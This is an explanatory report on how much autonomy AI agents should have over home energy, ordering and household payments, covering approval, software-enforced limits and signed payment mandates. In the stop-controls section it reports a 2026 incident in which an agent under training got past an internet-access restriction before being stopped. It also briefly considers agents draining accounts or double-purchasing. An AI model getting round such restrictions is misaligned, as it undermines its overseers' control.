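# How much autonomy AI agents should have over home energy, supply chains and household money

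## What the agents do, and what makes a decision consequential

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. Researchers and companies have built agents that schedule a home's appliances and car charger, agents that place orders and book freight for businesses, and, more recently, agents that can move a household's money. The people who build, study and regulate these systems disagree about which decisions an agent should make alone, which need somebody's approval first, and which people should make themselves. Much of the disagreement is about what happens between a request and the resulting action, and home energy is a well-documented case.

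### One evening's request

Suppose somebody plugs in an electric car at nine in the evening and types a request to have it charged by morning at the lowest cost. The home has a dynamic tariff, an electricity price that changes through the day. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) includes the complete instructions and tools of a research system that handles such requests. A language model runs in a loop. It writes a line of reasoning, names a single action and stops. Ordinary program code carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to start the next round. For the car, the loop runs roughly as follows.

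1. The model confirms that the request concerns home energy and calls for prices. The code returns 96 of them, one for each quarter-hour of the day.
2. The model calls for the household's calendar. An office day that begins at 08:00 implies a deadline that nobody typed.
3. The model passes the job to a second instance of itself, which has instructions about car charging only. This specialist calls a calculator that adds up the prices in every six-hour stretch, and it recommends a start time.
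4. The model schedules the charger, and the code turns the start time into 96 on-or-off values that a device controller can execute. On Austrian wholesale prices for 15 October 2025 the best start was 00:15, with charging over by 06:15.
5. The model ends the loop with a summary for the household.

None of the system's six tools lets the model ask the household what a vague phrase like "by morning" means, and its instructions say to assume 07:00 when no deadline appears. On that October night, someone leaving at 05:30 for an early shift that wasn't on the calendar would have driven off 45 minutes before charging finished. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, ran a similar loop on British half-hourly prices and also gave the model a tool for reporting that no schedule can meet the constraints. A tool for asking the user would be a small addition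 to either system. Whether an agent acts, refuses or asks depends largely on the tools and instructions its designers chose.

### Timers, thermostats and optimisers

Households have automated such jobs for decades with much simpler equipment. A timer starts the charger at the same hour every night, whatever the price. A thermostat follows a rule, such as turning on the heating when the temperature falls below 19 degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, classes such condition-action rules as "reactive" designs, which work only in situations the designer considered beforehand.

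An optimiser is a more serious rival. It treats the car as a mathematical problem. The charger draws 7.4 kilowatts, so each quarter-hour uses 1.85 kilowatt-hours. If C(t) is the price in quarter-hour t, counted from midnight, a six-hour session that starts at t costs

1.85 × [C(t) + C(t+1) + … + C(t+23)]

and the optimiser picks the cheapest t that finishes on time. A deadline of 07:00 is quarter-hour 28, so t + 24 may not exceed 28, and only five starts remain, from 00:00 to 01:00. Comparing five sums is trivial, and the answer is provably the cheapest. Both home-energy papers use an optimiser as their yardstick, which means that on cost alone an agent can at best draw level with it.

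The agent turns a household's request into the duration, deadline and power limits that an optimiser needs, in the right format. Both research groups count having to do this by hand among the reasons why few homes have a home energy management system (software that decides when appliances, car charger, heating or battery use electricity). The drawback is that the agent's constraints are now sentences that a model has to interpret. In El Makroum and colleagues' system, when the day's cheapest six hours end too late, the charging specialist's instructions direct it to the latest stretch that meets the deadline, whereas an optimiser would look for the cheapest one that does. Jonah and colleagues also caught models making a mistake that a timer cannot make, explaining a deadline correctly and then committing a schedule that broke it.

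In practice, it is not always clear what counts as an agent. In most earlier home systems, according to the same paper, the language model only translated the request and a conventional optimiser chose the schedule. Companies also define the word differently. Lassiter and Bent compare OpenAI's broad definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Mills (2026) objects that firms now label old rule-based workflows "agentic", and reserves the term for systems that decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to seek human input. The car-charging system meets that standard only in part, since its instructions largely fix the order of the steps and it cannot seek human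 input. It still counts as an agent for this report's purposes because the model itself commits the schedule.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded the autonomy of machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, through the levels of driving automation, to a scale made for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present that scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses it to classify agents already on the market. Each level is named after the role left to the user. The last column below applies the levels to the car.

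| User's role | Who does what | Control the user must have | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans; the agent helps when called | The agent acts only on invocation or approval | The agent lists cheap hours; the user sets the charger |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both act | Either can hand over control; both see progress | The user edits the agent's draft schedule |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work; the user supplies knowledge and preferences | Ways to give feedback richer than yes or no | The agent asks when the car leaves, then schedules |
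| 4. Approver | The agent does the work and stops when blocked or before a consequential action | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | The agent prepares the 00:15 start and waits for a yes |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | The agent schedules; the user finds out from the log |

El Makroum and colleagues' system comes closest to the observer level, although car charging doesn't require that level. This illustrates Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and the setting it works in. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to carry out an intention, which grows with the tools the agent has. An agent that runs all day unwatched with only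 a calculator has high autonomy but little agency. A highly capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

Working systems partly support the claim. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for dispatching mine equipment that lets the operator choose between suggestion, approval and automatic action for each agent and each class of situation, so one product can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the permitted level to how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept, and predicts that most real applications will stay within the lower three of its five levels.

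Still, the claim shows only that designers can choose an agent's level of autonomy. Which level is wise depends partly on the agent's capability, and capability also affects the measure of autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose. They would have an agent attempt a task alone, then add human help in stages until it reaches a pass mark. An agent might need that help because its designers told it to ask or because it can't do the task without it, and the score would not show which.

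The Mills Review borrows the five roles for finance but uses "consultant" in two senses. For Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The review's diagram keeps this meaning, with the example of an agent that builds a switching plan and asks for preferences. Its executive summary reverses the roles, so that the AI compares options and recommends "while the human decides". Readers have picked up the second meaning, including the law firm Slaughter and May in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* and the payments company GoCardless in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), which credits the diagram even though the diagram uses the first meaning.

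The slip matters for anyone who wants to use the scale as a permission setting. On the executive summary's reading, an agent at the consultant level does less than one at the collaborator level below it, which already acts alongside the user, so autonomy no longer rises with each level. A customer who agreed to the consultant level might expect a suggestion and find the agent already switching their provider. Feng and colleagues' definition keeps the levels in order. The top level also differs. Their observer can only read logs and shut the agent off, whereas the observer in Mills watches a system that works within boundaries agreed in advance. The argument for letting agents act alone relies heavily on those boundaries.

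### What makes a decision consequential

The approver level depends on which actions count as "consequential", and Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may have trouble identifying them. A workable definition of a consequential decision is one where an error would cause someone a material loss of money, safety, comfort or service, especially if it is hard to undo. Five features help in judging whether a decision meets this definition.

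How consequential a decision is depends partly on the size of the possible loss, in rare bad cases as well as on average. It also depends on reversibility, which is easier to misjudge. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, fixed by what the tool does and how difficult or expensive the action is to undo in practice, regardless of who authorised it. A person's approval of a payment doesn't make the money easier to recover. The time it takes someone to notice an error matters because it determines how long the losses continue and often whether the error can still be reversed. It also matters who is harmed, since a company that sets an agent's autonomy has less reason to be careful when its customers bear the losses.

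The last feature is whether errors are correlated, which the average number of errors doesn't show. Suppose 10,000 homes each have an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a bad schedule on any night. On average, ten homes a night will get a bad schedule, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the number will rarely exceed twenty. If they all have the same cause, such as a shared model that misreads a price feed, all 10,000 homes will get a bad schedule on about one night in a thousand, and none will on the other nights.

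Starting a dishwasher scores low on nearly every measure of consequence. The machine in El Makroum and colleagues' tests draws 1.8 kilowatts for 90 minutes, or 2.7 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a cycle costs about 80 cents, and running it at a badly chosen hour wastes part of that. The household can cancel until the machine starts, will know the result by breakfast, and bears any loss itself. The exception is correlation, because ten thousand dishwashers that start in the same cheap quarter-hour draw 18 megawatts between them, and any trouble this causes falls on the local network and everybody connected to it.

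A shop's agent might reorder 500 cases of a product when 50 would do. The shop then loses money storing, discounting or throwing away the other 450, and for fresh food the loss could be most of their value. Whether the shop can undo the order depends on the supplier's terms and on whether the goods have left the warehouse. If nobody reads the confirmation, the first sign of trouble may be the delivery. The shop bears the first loss, but the supplier may mistake the order for real demand and increase its own orders. This is how the bullwhip effect begins, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shop to wholesaler to factory. Shops that run the same model on similar sales data could also over-order in the same week.

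A transfer of savings has the widest range of consequences of the three. If an agent moves £20,000 to another account of the same owner at a slightly worse rate, the owner loses a little interest, and a second transfer fixes the mistake unless the new account locks the money in. The same command with the wrong payee can lose the whole sum, and recovery then depends on where the money went and who has a duty to refund it. A household that checks its savings twice a year may not find out for months. On correlation, Mills raises the theoretical possibility that if enough customers delegated their finances, agents searching for better deals would keep money constantly moving and change how banks price savings. Doing nothing also has a cost, since £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in the UK, according to the review.

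The two transfers use the same tool and belong to the same domain, but one is trivial and the other could be ruinous. So each action has to be labelled individually, taking into account its amount and recipient, and a single autonomy setting for a whole product is too crude. Mills expects retail finance to use tiers of this kind, with more automation for routine, easily reversed actions and stronger controls for high-value ones. If the agent classifies its own actions, an error can let a dangerous one through without any request for approval, which is a good reason for the user, or fixed code, to set the conditions for approval beforehand.

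### Three positions

On the approval view, a person should approve every consequential action before it takes effect. On the enforced-limits view, an agent may act alone as long as software outside the model limits its actions and blocks any that exceed those limits. On the full-automation view, agents should make routine decisions without human involvement, because that involvement costs more than it saves.

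*Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) gives an example of enforced limits in a home. A deterministic check, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules, stopped every invalid plan the models produced. Jonah and colleagues also want an independent check on each schedule before any device switches on. Feng and colleagues are wary of the observer level, but they accept one argument for full automation, that a user's intervention can make the result worse when the information is too complex for the user to follow. They also cite Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

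These views differ more over facts than over values. If people who approve actions all day stop reading them, requiring approval adds delay and little safety. The enforced-limits view depends on whether anyone can write down the limits that matter, since a check that a schedule meets a 07:00 deadline will pass one that fails the person who leaves at 05:30. Full automation looks best on average results, so it is the most exposed to rare large losses and to thousands of homes responding to one price signal in the same minute. How often agents go wrong, and who pays when they do, differ between homes, supply chains and bank accounts.

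## The case for a person approving every consequential action

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people increase as users give an agent more control. They rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to call and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond any constraints set in advance. They call only this top rank "fully autonomous", and it is the only one they say nobody should build.

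By that standard the car-charging agent is not fully autonomous, because its model can only choose among six tools. A savings agent with a single payment tool wouldn't be either, even if it could empty the account. So the approval view goes further than the paper's conclusion, but it shares the paper's reasoning. Errors can build up over many steps, and steps that look safe individually can cause harm together. An agent given access to a bank account for shopping could also drain it. For these reasons Mitchell and colleagues prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, in which people keep some control.

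They reached this view by sorting claims from research, product marketing, surveys and news under values such as safety and privacy. They didn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy go wrong, and they found that some benefits also grow with autonomy. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems, whereas a householder who sees only the agent's own summary on a phone has no independent evidence to check it against. The example therefore supports giving approvers better information as much as it supports requiring their approval.

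In 2026 unions and regulators called for different degrees of human authority over AI. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, calls for a law requiring human oversight of high-risk decisions at work in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Its European counterpart, ETUC, wants workplace AI to follow a "human in control principle" in *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe's jobs*. Oversight and control are looser demands than approval, since a person who can stop or reverse an agent has both without approving each action. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority comes closer to requiring approval. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, including payments, but concedes that continuous oversight of everything agents do is impractical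 at scale.

Current practice is mostly cautious. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in which 80% of 105 financial firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Consumers are cautious too. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports a survey, cited by UK regulators, in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

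### Four reasons to ask first

One reason to require approval is that a person may have relevant information that the agent lacks. An agent that turns the heating down during expensive hours may have no record of a sick relative asleep in the spare room. An ordering agent may choose the cheapest supplier when the buyer has heard that this supplier has stopped paying its drivers. More data would narrow the gap, but much of what people know is recent, private or hearsay, and nobody enters it into a system. The TUC similarly argues that workers understand the tasks and risks of their workplaces in a way that boards and technology companies do not. Context also matters in choosing who approves, because a manager at head office who signs off a shop's order may have no more information about the shop than the agent does.

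The argument from consent is that agreeing to a goal is not agreeing to every means of reaching it. Someone who asks for a better return on their savings hasn't agreed to lock the money up for two years. Busch's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) says that EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that they are taking on an obligation to pay, and that it is unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. Consent can also go out of date, because a customer who agreed to one version of a product may never have considered the powers a later update adds. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an update that allows new actions or reduces human oversight can change a product's legal position even if its purpose stays the same.

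Nobody can undo some actions, such as paying a deposit to a supplier that then collapses or sending money to a fraudster who withdraws it at once. A person can prevent these losses only by refusing before the agent acts. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, and it has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

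Finally, responsibility seems to require somebody who could have said no. When an agent chooses an action and carries it out, the user can reply that they never saw it, and the developer can reply that the user set the goal. An approver who had a real chance to refuse cannot make either excuse. (Who is liable in law is a separate question.)

However, requiring a person's approval can shift blame onto them without giving them much more control. The TUC also describes social workers who use AI tools to transcribe and summarise meetings. The tools save them paperwork, but the social workers remain legally accountable for the accuracy of every note, so they have the extra work of finding the tools' errors and are liable for any they miss. To be meaningfully responsible, an approver needs enough time and information to judge the action, and the freedom to refuse it.

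### How an approval request works

An approval request starts with a trigger. IMDA lists four kinds:

- high stakes, such as an action that may create a legal liability;
- irreversibility, as with payments or the permanent deletion of data;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- a limit that the user has set, such as a maximum price for purchases made without asking.

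Ordinary code can test for most of these triggers, for example by comparing a payment with a limit or a route with the median. Low-risk tasks need no trigger. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a blog post for the UK's data protection regulator, gives restaurant reservations as an example of a task where automation could be beneficial.

The approver needs to see what they are approving. IMDA recommends a short request that makes the risk clear, instead of long logs or raw data. It describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent, which explains complicated commands in plain language and mentions any side effects. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may write an equally mistaken explanation. A payment request would be safer if it took the amount and the payee's name directly from the payment system.

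A yes or no is enough for a simple action, but a person reviewing a complicated plan may do better to edit it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking the approver for a written reason. Designers also have to decide how long an approval lasts. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy requires approval again.

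IMDA advises denying the action by default if nobody answers. This fail-closed design works well when doing nothing is harmless. But suppose the car from the earlier example needs six hours of charging by 07:00, and its owner is asleep when the request arrives. If she approves at 06:00, the car will get 7.4 of the 44.4 kilowatt-hours it needs. A better default would start charging at 01:00, the latest start that meets the deadline, and let her cancel.

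On Feng and colleagues' scale, collaborators and consultants review the agent's plan before work starts, whereas an approver can see the plan but has no say in it. Reviewing the plan shows how the steps fit together, which a person approving them one at a time can miss. An ordering agent might ask on Monday to cancel one supplier's delivery and on Tuesday to book a cheaper one from another. Both requests look sensible, and only the plan shows that the shelves will be empty on Wednesday. But approving each step can catch changes that happen after somebody has agreed to the plan.

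Feng and colleagues recommend the approver level for work with many lower-stakes decisions. For high-stakes work that requires expertise, they suggest the operator level, where the user does the planning. This is awkward for the approval view, which relies on approvers most when the stakes are high. An approver usually confirms or rejects an option the agent has already chosen, while a user at the consultant level can say what matters before the agent chooses. If the purpose is to use the person's knowledge, an open question early on may work better than a yes-or-no question at the end.

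### Three requests

The following cases are invented, but they show how much depends on the wording and timing of a request.

A home energy agent proposes to let the house cool from 20 to 15 degrees between 01:00 and 06:00, which would save £1.50. The owner requires it to get her approval for anything below 17 degrees. The request lists the rooms, the hours and the lowest temperature. Her father is ill in the spare room, so she edits the plan to keep that room at 20 and approves the rest. If the request had mentioned only the saving, she might well have approved it unchanged. If she hadn't answered, the heating would have stayed on and she would have missed the £1.50 saving.

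In the second case, a strike closes the usual route for a £12,000 load of chilled food. The agent finds another route that takes two days instead of one and costs £400 more. Because the route is twice as long as the median, the agent has to ask the logistics manager, and the carrier will hold the space only until 16:00. The manager is in a meeting and approves at 17:10. The next lorry leaves three days later. The food had nine days of shelf life and will now arrive with four instead of seven. The retailer requires six, so it rejects the whole load.

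The approval request protected the company from wasting £400 but cost it £12,000. Denying by default didn't help, because silence had the same effect as a refusal. The company could have put the deadline on the request and sent it to a second person at 15:00. It could also have approved in advance any route that added less than £500. A person would still be giving approval, but earlier and for a whole class of actions.

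A late answer matters much less when an agent proposes moving savings. Suppose an owner asks for a better rate, and her agent proposes moving £20,000 into a two-year account that pays half a percentage point more. The request shows the payee, the extra £100 a year and the two-year lock, and she refuses because she needs the money for a house deposit in the spring. A week's delay in replying would have cost her at most about £2 in interest.

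### When stopping or undoing would be enough

The strongest argument for requiring a person's approval beforehand is that some actions are hard to undo, though this argument applies only to those actions. Designers can sometimes make them easier to stop. For example, if a bank holds payments to new payees for a day, the customer can cancel a mistaken transfer without having approved it first, but only if they check the account before the hold ends.

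The argument from context shows that an agent should learn what the person knows before the damage is done. Approval is one way to do this, but the owner could also have told the agent about her father when he arrived, or turned the heating back up. Turning it up later won't work if everyone is asleep or he is too ill to reach the thermostat. Similarly, what the buyer knows about the failing supplier is of little use once the deposit is paid. The argument therefore supports approval most strongly where the action is irreversible or nobody would notice the error in time.

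An undo button does less to answer the argument from consent. Returning someone's money repairs the loss, but it doesn't mean they agreed to the payment. But people often consent to a class of payments in advance, as with a direct debit. The Payments Association, an industry body, distinguishes "Copilot Checkout", where the customer confirms the payment, from "Delegated Autopay", where the agent pays within rules on things like amount and category. Both can involve real consent, as long as the rules for Delegated Autopay are specific enough. A rule like "groceries up to £80 a week" probably is specific enough, but "improve my finances" is not.

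A person can also be responsible for an agent's action without approving it first. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, supports a "human in command" principle that includes a right for workers to challenge and overturn automated decisions after they are made. Somebody who watches an agent and has time to stop it could have prevented the harm just as an approver could, so responsibility depends on whether the person had a real chance to intervene.

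These arguments therefore justify requiring fresh approval for only some consequential actions. These are actions that the person has not already specifically agreed to, and that are either hard to undo or whose errors would go unnoticed for too long.

Even for this group, approval is useful only if the approver reads the request. The main objection to the approval view is that people who see many requests stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually right. An unread approval adds no knowledge of the situation, is hardly consent, prevents no irreversible mistake and leaves somebody responsible in name only. IMDA suggests watching for approvers who answer very quickly or rarely refuse, but a low refusal rate could also mean the agent makes few mistakes. A better test is to mix known errors into ordinary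 requests and count how many the approvers refuse.

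## The case for letting agents act alone within enforced limits

Suppose a household's agent makes thirty payments in a month, and twenty-eight are ordinary bills and groceries. If every payment needs approval, the owner gets thirty requests and will probably skim most of them. The argument for enforced limits is that she should describe the ordinary payments once, in advance, and hear from the agent only about the other two.

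The limits have to be enforced by software outside the model. A model instructed to "never spend more than £100" has to interpret that instruction and may get it wrong. The rule becomes an enforced limit when the bank's software rejects any payment over £100.

GoCardless supports this view for payments. It wants agents to act within limits that customers have agreed to, and it expects customers to relax their control over time, as they did with contactless cards. The company has an interest in the outcome because it sells payment services, and its own survey only partly supports this view. Of the UK consumers surveyed, 64% were open to AI managing their recurring payments if they kept control over limits or final approval, a condition that combines two of the rival views. The most common requirement for trusting such a service, chosen by 45%, was approval of every payment. Consumers were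 also more comfortable with AI adjusting, pausing or cancelling existing payments than setting up new ones, a distinction that software can easily enforce.

Arun Kumar of the technology company Altimetrik makes a similar case for businesses in SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*. He argues that auditing every model creates the bottlenecks automation was supposed to remove, so managers should sort uses of AI by the cost of failure. A model that chooses cartons can run freely, because a box that is too big wastes a little cardboard and is easy to correct. Senior managers should closely review a model that decides every day whether freight needs a whole truck, since half-empty trailers and cancelled drivers cost money immediately.

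### Limits that ordinary code can enforce

A spending cap is the simplest limit, because the code only has to compare two numbers. A cap on each payment is weak by itself, since an agent with a £100 cap could make fifty payments in an afternoon. A weekly or monthly cap limits total spending, but the software then has to keep a running total.

A list of permitted payees or suppliers deals with a different danger, money going to the wrong place. If an agent can pay only the landlord, the energy company and two supermarkets, a fraudster who deceives it gets nothing. The list won't stop the agent from paying the landlord twice. A person also has to update it, for example when a flood closes every supplier a shop has approved.

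Caps and lists are deterministic checks, and ordinary code can run more complex ones, such as testing whether an order will fit in the warehouse. These checks should fail closed, like the one in the home scheduler that stopped every invalid plan. Blocking an action can also do harm, as with the car that needs charging by morning, so the code needs a fallback, such as the household's old timer setting. These limits don't help when the agent fails to act, for example by not paying a bill.

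Delayed execution means the system waits before acting, as with the one-day bank hold described earlier, so the owner can still cancel. An undo period starts after the action, when the recipient already has the money and must return it, so it usually works with a supermarket but not with a thief. Both tools depend on the owner noticing the error, so the bank or shop should notify the owner rather than leaving this to the agent.

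An escalation threshold is the point at which an agent must pass a decision to a person. A household might let its agent pay anything up to £100 alone, require approval between £100 and £1,000, and block larger payments. Thresholds can also be based on patterns. Kumar recommends a "variance trigger", which sends unusual outputs, such as a delivery route with too many stops or one that skips a regional hub, to a person before anyone acts on them. He would also run a second model, perhaps an older version of the first, on the same data and alert people when the two disagree widely. This could catch errors that a fixed range would miss, although two versions of one model may well make the same mistake.

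Stop controls let a person halt an agent. A good one cuts off the agent's access to the money or devices, so it works even if the model ignores an instruction to stop. Stop controls are often too slow to prevent a single action, since a bank transfer, for example, can finish in seconds. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a September 2026 incident in which an agent OpenAI was training got past a restriction on internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm, for instance if it has cancelled one supplier and not yet booked the next. Stop controls are more useful against a long run of small errors, where most of the damage is still to come.

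People can loosen any of these limits as evidence accumulates. Kumar gives the example of a model that used to weigh five variables and now weighs fifteen. Before letting it weigh thirty, he would compare its results with actual outcomes and require a set level of accuracy.

### A payment with signed limits

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, combines several of these tools. It uses mandates, which are digital records of what a user has authorised, each with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later change. The first version, which Google announced in September 2025, had an "intent mandate" for the shopper's instructions and a "cart mandate" for the exact item and price, as IBM's *AI gets a wallet* explains. Version 0.2 replaced them with a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a payment mandate for how they pay.

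Google released version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 in late August. The standard is unfinished, and a FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop it, as Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports. Lumar (2026), which tracks such standards for website owners, listed only early pilots in July and no verified production use by third parties.

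Each mandate can be open or closed. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says an open mandate holds the user's constraints and goals, while a closed one authorises a specific amount for a final purchase. The documentation includes sample mandates for buying one pair of limited-edition trainers from one named shop for at most $200. If the user wants the agent to buy them while she is away, the purchase works as follows.

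1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoes, the quantity and the shop. The payment mandate sets the $200 ceiling, names the payee and refers to the checkout mandate. Both sample mandates expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows the user both mandates, and she approves them with a fingerprint or similar. The protocol doesn't allow a language model to run this screen. After signing, she can leave.
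3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the final price of $199.
4. The agent uses its own digital key to sign closed mandates that are tied to that exact checkout.
5. The user's wallet compares the closed payment mandate with her limits. If the payment fits, the wallet releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop compares the basket with the checkout mandate, and its payment processor verifies the payment mandate. Both return signed receipts.

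AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all this checking to run in deterministic code, even if the shop uses an agent to talk to customers. The protocol also has a mode in which the user is present, sees the final basket and signs the closed mandates herself, which amounts to the approval view. Google cites limited-run tickets as a reason for having both modes, because an agent authorized in advance can buy them as soon as they go on sale.

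The shop sees only part of what the user signed. Its copy of the checkout mandate shows that the agent may buy these shoes there. If she had also listed a second style, the agent wouldn't need to reveal it. The $200 ceiling is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. Under UCP, a companion standard for online shopping, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. Keeping the ceiling from the shop makes sense because a shop that knew the ceiling could charge $200 for $199 shoes. The protocol also lets shops process their own payments, which weakens the separation.

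The same rules apply if the shop raises the price to $205 after the agent has signed for $199. The shop must compare the signed mandate with its latest checkout and reject the purchase because they no longer match. The agent can request a new checkout, but $205 exceeds the $200 limit, so the agent must get a new mandate from the user or give up. If the new price were $199.50, the agent could sign again without asking her. A user who had approved the exact $199 purchase herself would have to approve any new price. The shop can also send the decision back to the user when its software can't tell whether a purchase meets her conditions.

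The protection against double purchases is weaker than the others. An agent might try to use a single approval to buy two pairs of shoes, each within the $200 limit. The protocol includes an instruction not to present a second purchase until the agent has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, but wallets and card networks "may" refuse duplicates and don't have to. The protection therefore depends largely on how the agent's developer handles the signing key. The documentation suggests that ordinary code should check each mandate before signing it. If the model could use the key freely, the rule against double purchases would again be only an instruction. Users can sign limits on amounts, budgets, payees, frequency and dates, but they can't set an undo period. In the sample purchase, the user could reverse the sale only through the shop's 30-day returns policy.

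### When an agent should ask

None of this determines where the user should set the limits. A simple calculation helps. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the average loss if it is, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review, including any delay. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a person reviews the action first, only the errors they miss get through, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Asking is cheaper when

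p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The table applies the test to four actions, using illustrative numbers.

| Action | p | d | L | p × d × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the dishwasher | 0.05 | 0.5 | £0.50 | about 1p |
| Reorder stock in bulk | 0.02 | 0.4 | £15,000 | £120 |
| Make an irrevocable payment of £5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | £5,000 | £12.50 |
| Move £5,000 between one's own accounts | 0.005 | 0.5 | about £2 | under 1p |

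If the householder values her time at £15 an hour, even a ten-second glance at the dishwasher request costs her 4p, so the agent should just start the machine. Spending two minutes checking the irrevocable payment costs her 50p and prevents an average loss of £12.50, so the agent should ask. Twenty minutes of a buyer's time on the bulk order, at £30 an hour, costs the shop £10, which is also well worth it.

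Waiting for approval can cost more than the review could save. In the earlier example of the strike, the agent wanted to spend an extra £400 to save a £12,000 load of food. Even a perfect reviewer could have saved at most £400. If the chance of an answer arriving too late was more than one in thirty, the expected cost of waiting was more than £400, and the company should have let the agent book the route.

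Limits should depend on reversibility as well as size, because the amount alone is a poor guide to how much loss a review prevents. The two £5,000 transactions have the same chance of error, but reviewing the irrevocable payment prevents 2,500 times as much loss as reviewing the transfer between the owner's own accounts. A mistaken transfer loses her only £2, perhaps two weeks of slightly better interest before she moves the money back. Reviewing an irrevocable payment of £50 to a stranger prevents an average loss of 12.5p, 25 times the figure for the £5,000 transfer. If that payment were worth checking and the transfer weren't, a single threshold of, say, £1,000 would flag the transfer and miss the payment.

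Designers can also reduce L, the average loss from an error. Suppose the bank holds the £5,000 payment for a day and the owner would notice and cancel four errors in five. L falls from £5,000 to £1,000, and the value of asking first falls from £12.50 to £2.50. That value probably falls further, because an error she misses during the hold is likely one she would also have missed if asked first.

d isn't fixed either. It is zero for a reviewer who approves everything without reading, and unnecessary requests may make people less careful with the important ones. If frequent questions about dishwashers reduced d for the £5,000 payment from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected loss on each such payment would rise by £5.

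The test has a serious weakness: it considers only average losses. Suppose an agent has one chance in 100,000 of sending a household's entire £20,000 savings to a fraudster. With d at 0.5, asking prevents an average loss of 10p, less than the 50p cost of the review, so under the test the agent should go ahead. But one household losing all its savings is much worse than 20,000 households losing £1 each.

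The estimate of p is also least reliable when errors are rare. A developer who ran 10,000 trial payments without such an error could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, asking would be worth £3, and the result of the test would be reversed.

The household therefore needs a second rule, which caps the worst loss it will accept, whatever the average loss. Approval can't enforce this cap, because a reviewer with a d of 0.5 lets half the errors through. Instead, the agent shouldn't be able to take any action that could lose more than the cap. The simplest method is to keep most of the savings in an account that the agent can't reach, or one that lets it send money only to the owner's other accounts. Below the cap, whether the agent acts alone or asks depends on how p × d × L compares with c.

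### Harms that nobody listed

A limit covers only what somebody thought to write down. One example in the documentation is a request to buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the number of tickets and the price, but the protocol has no ready-made limit for "near the main stage". Developers can add new kinds of limit if they specify exactly how to test them. Otherwise, the agent has to list acceptable seats in advance or bring the user back to choose.

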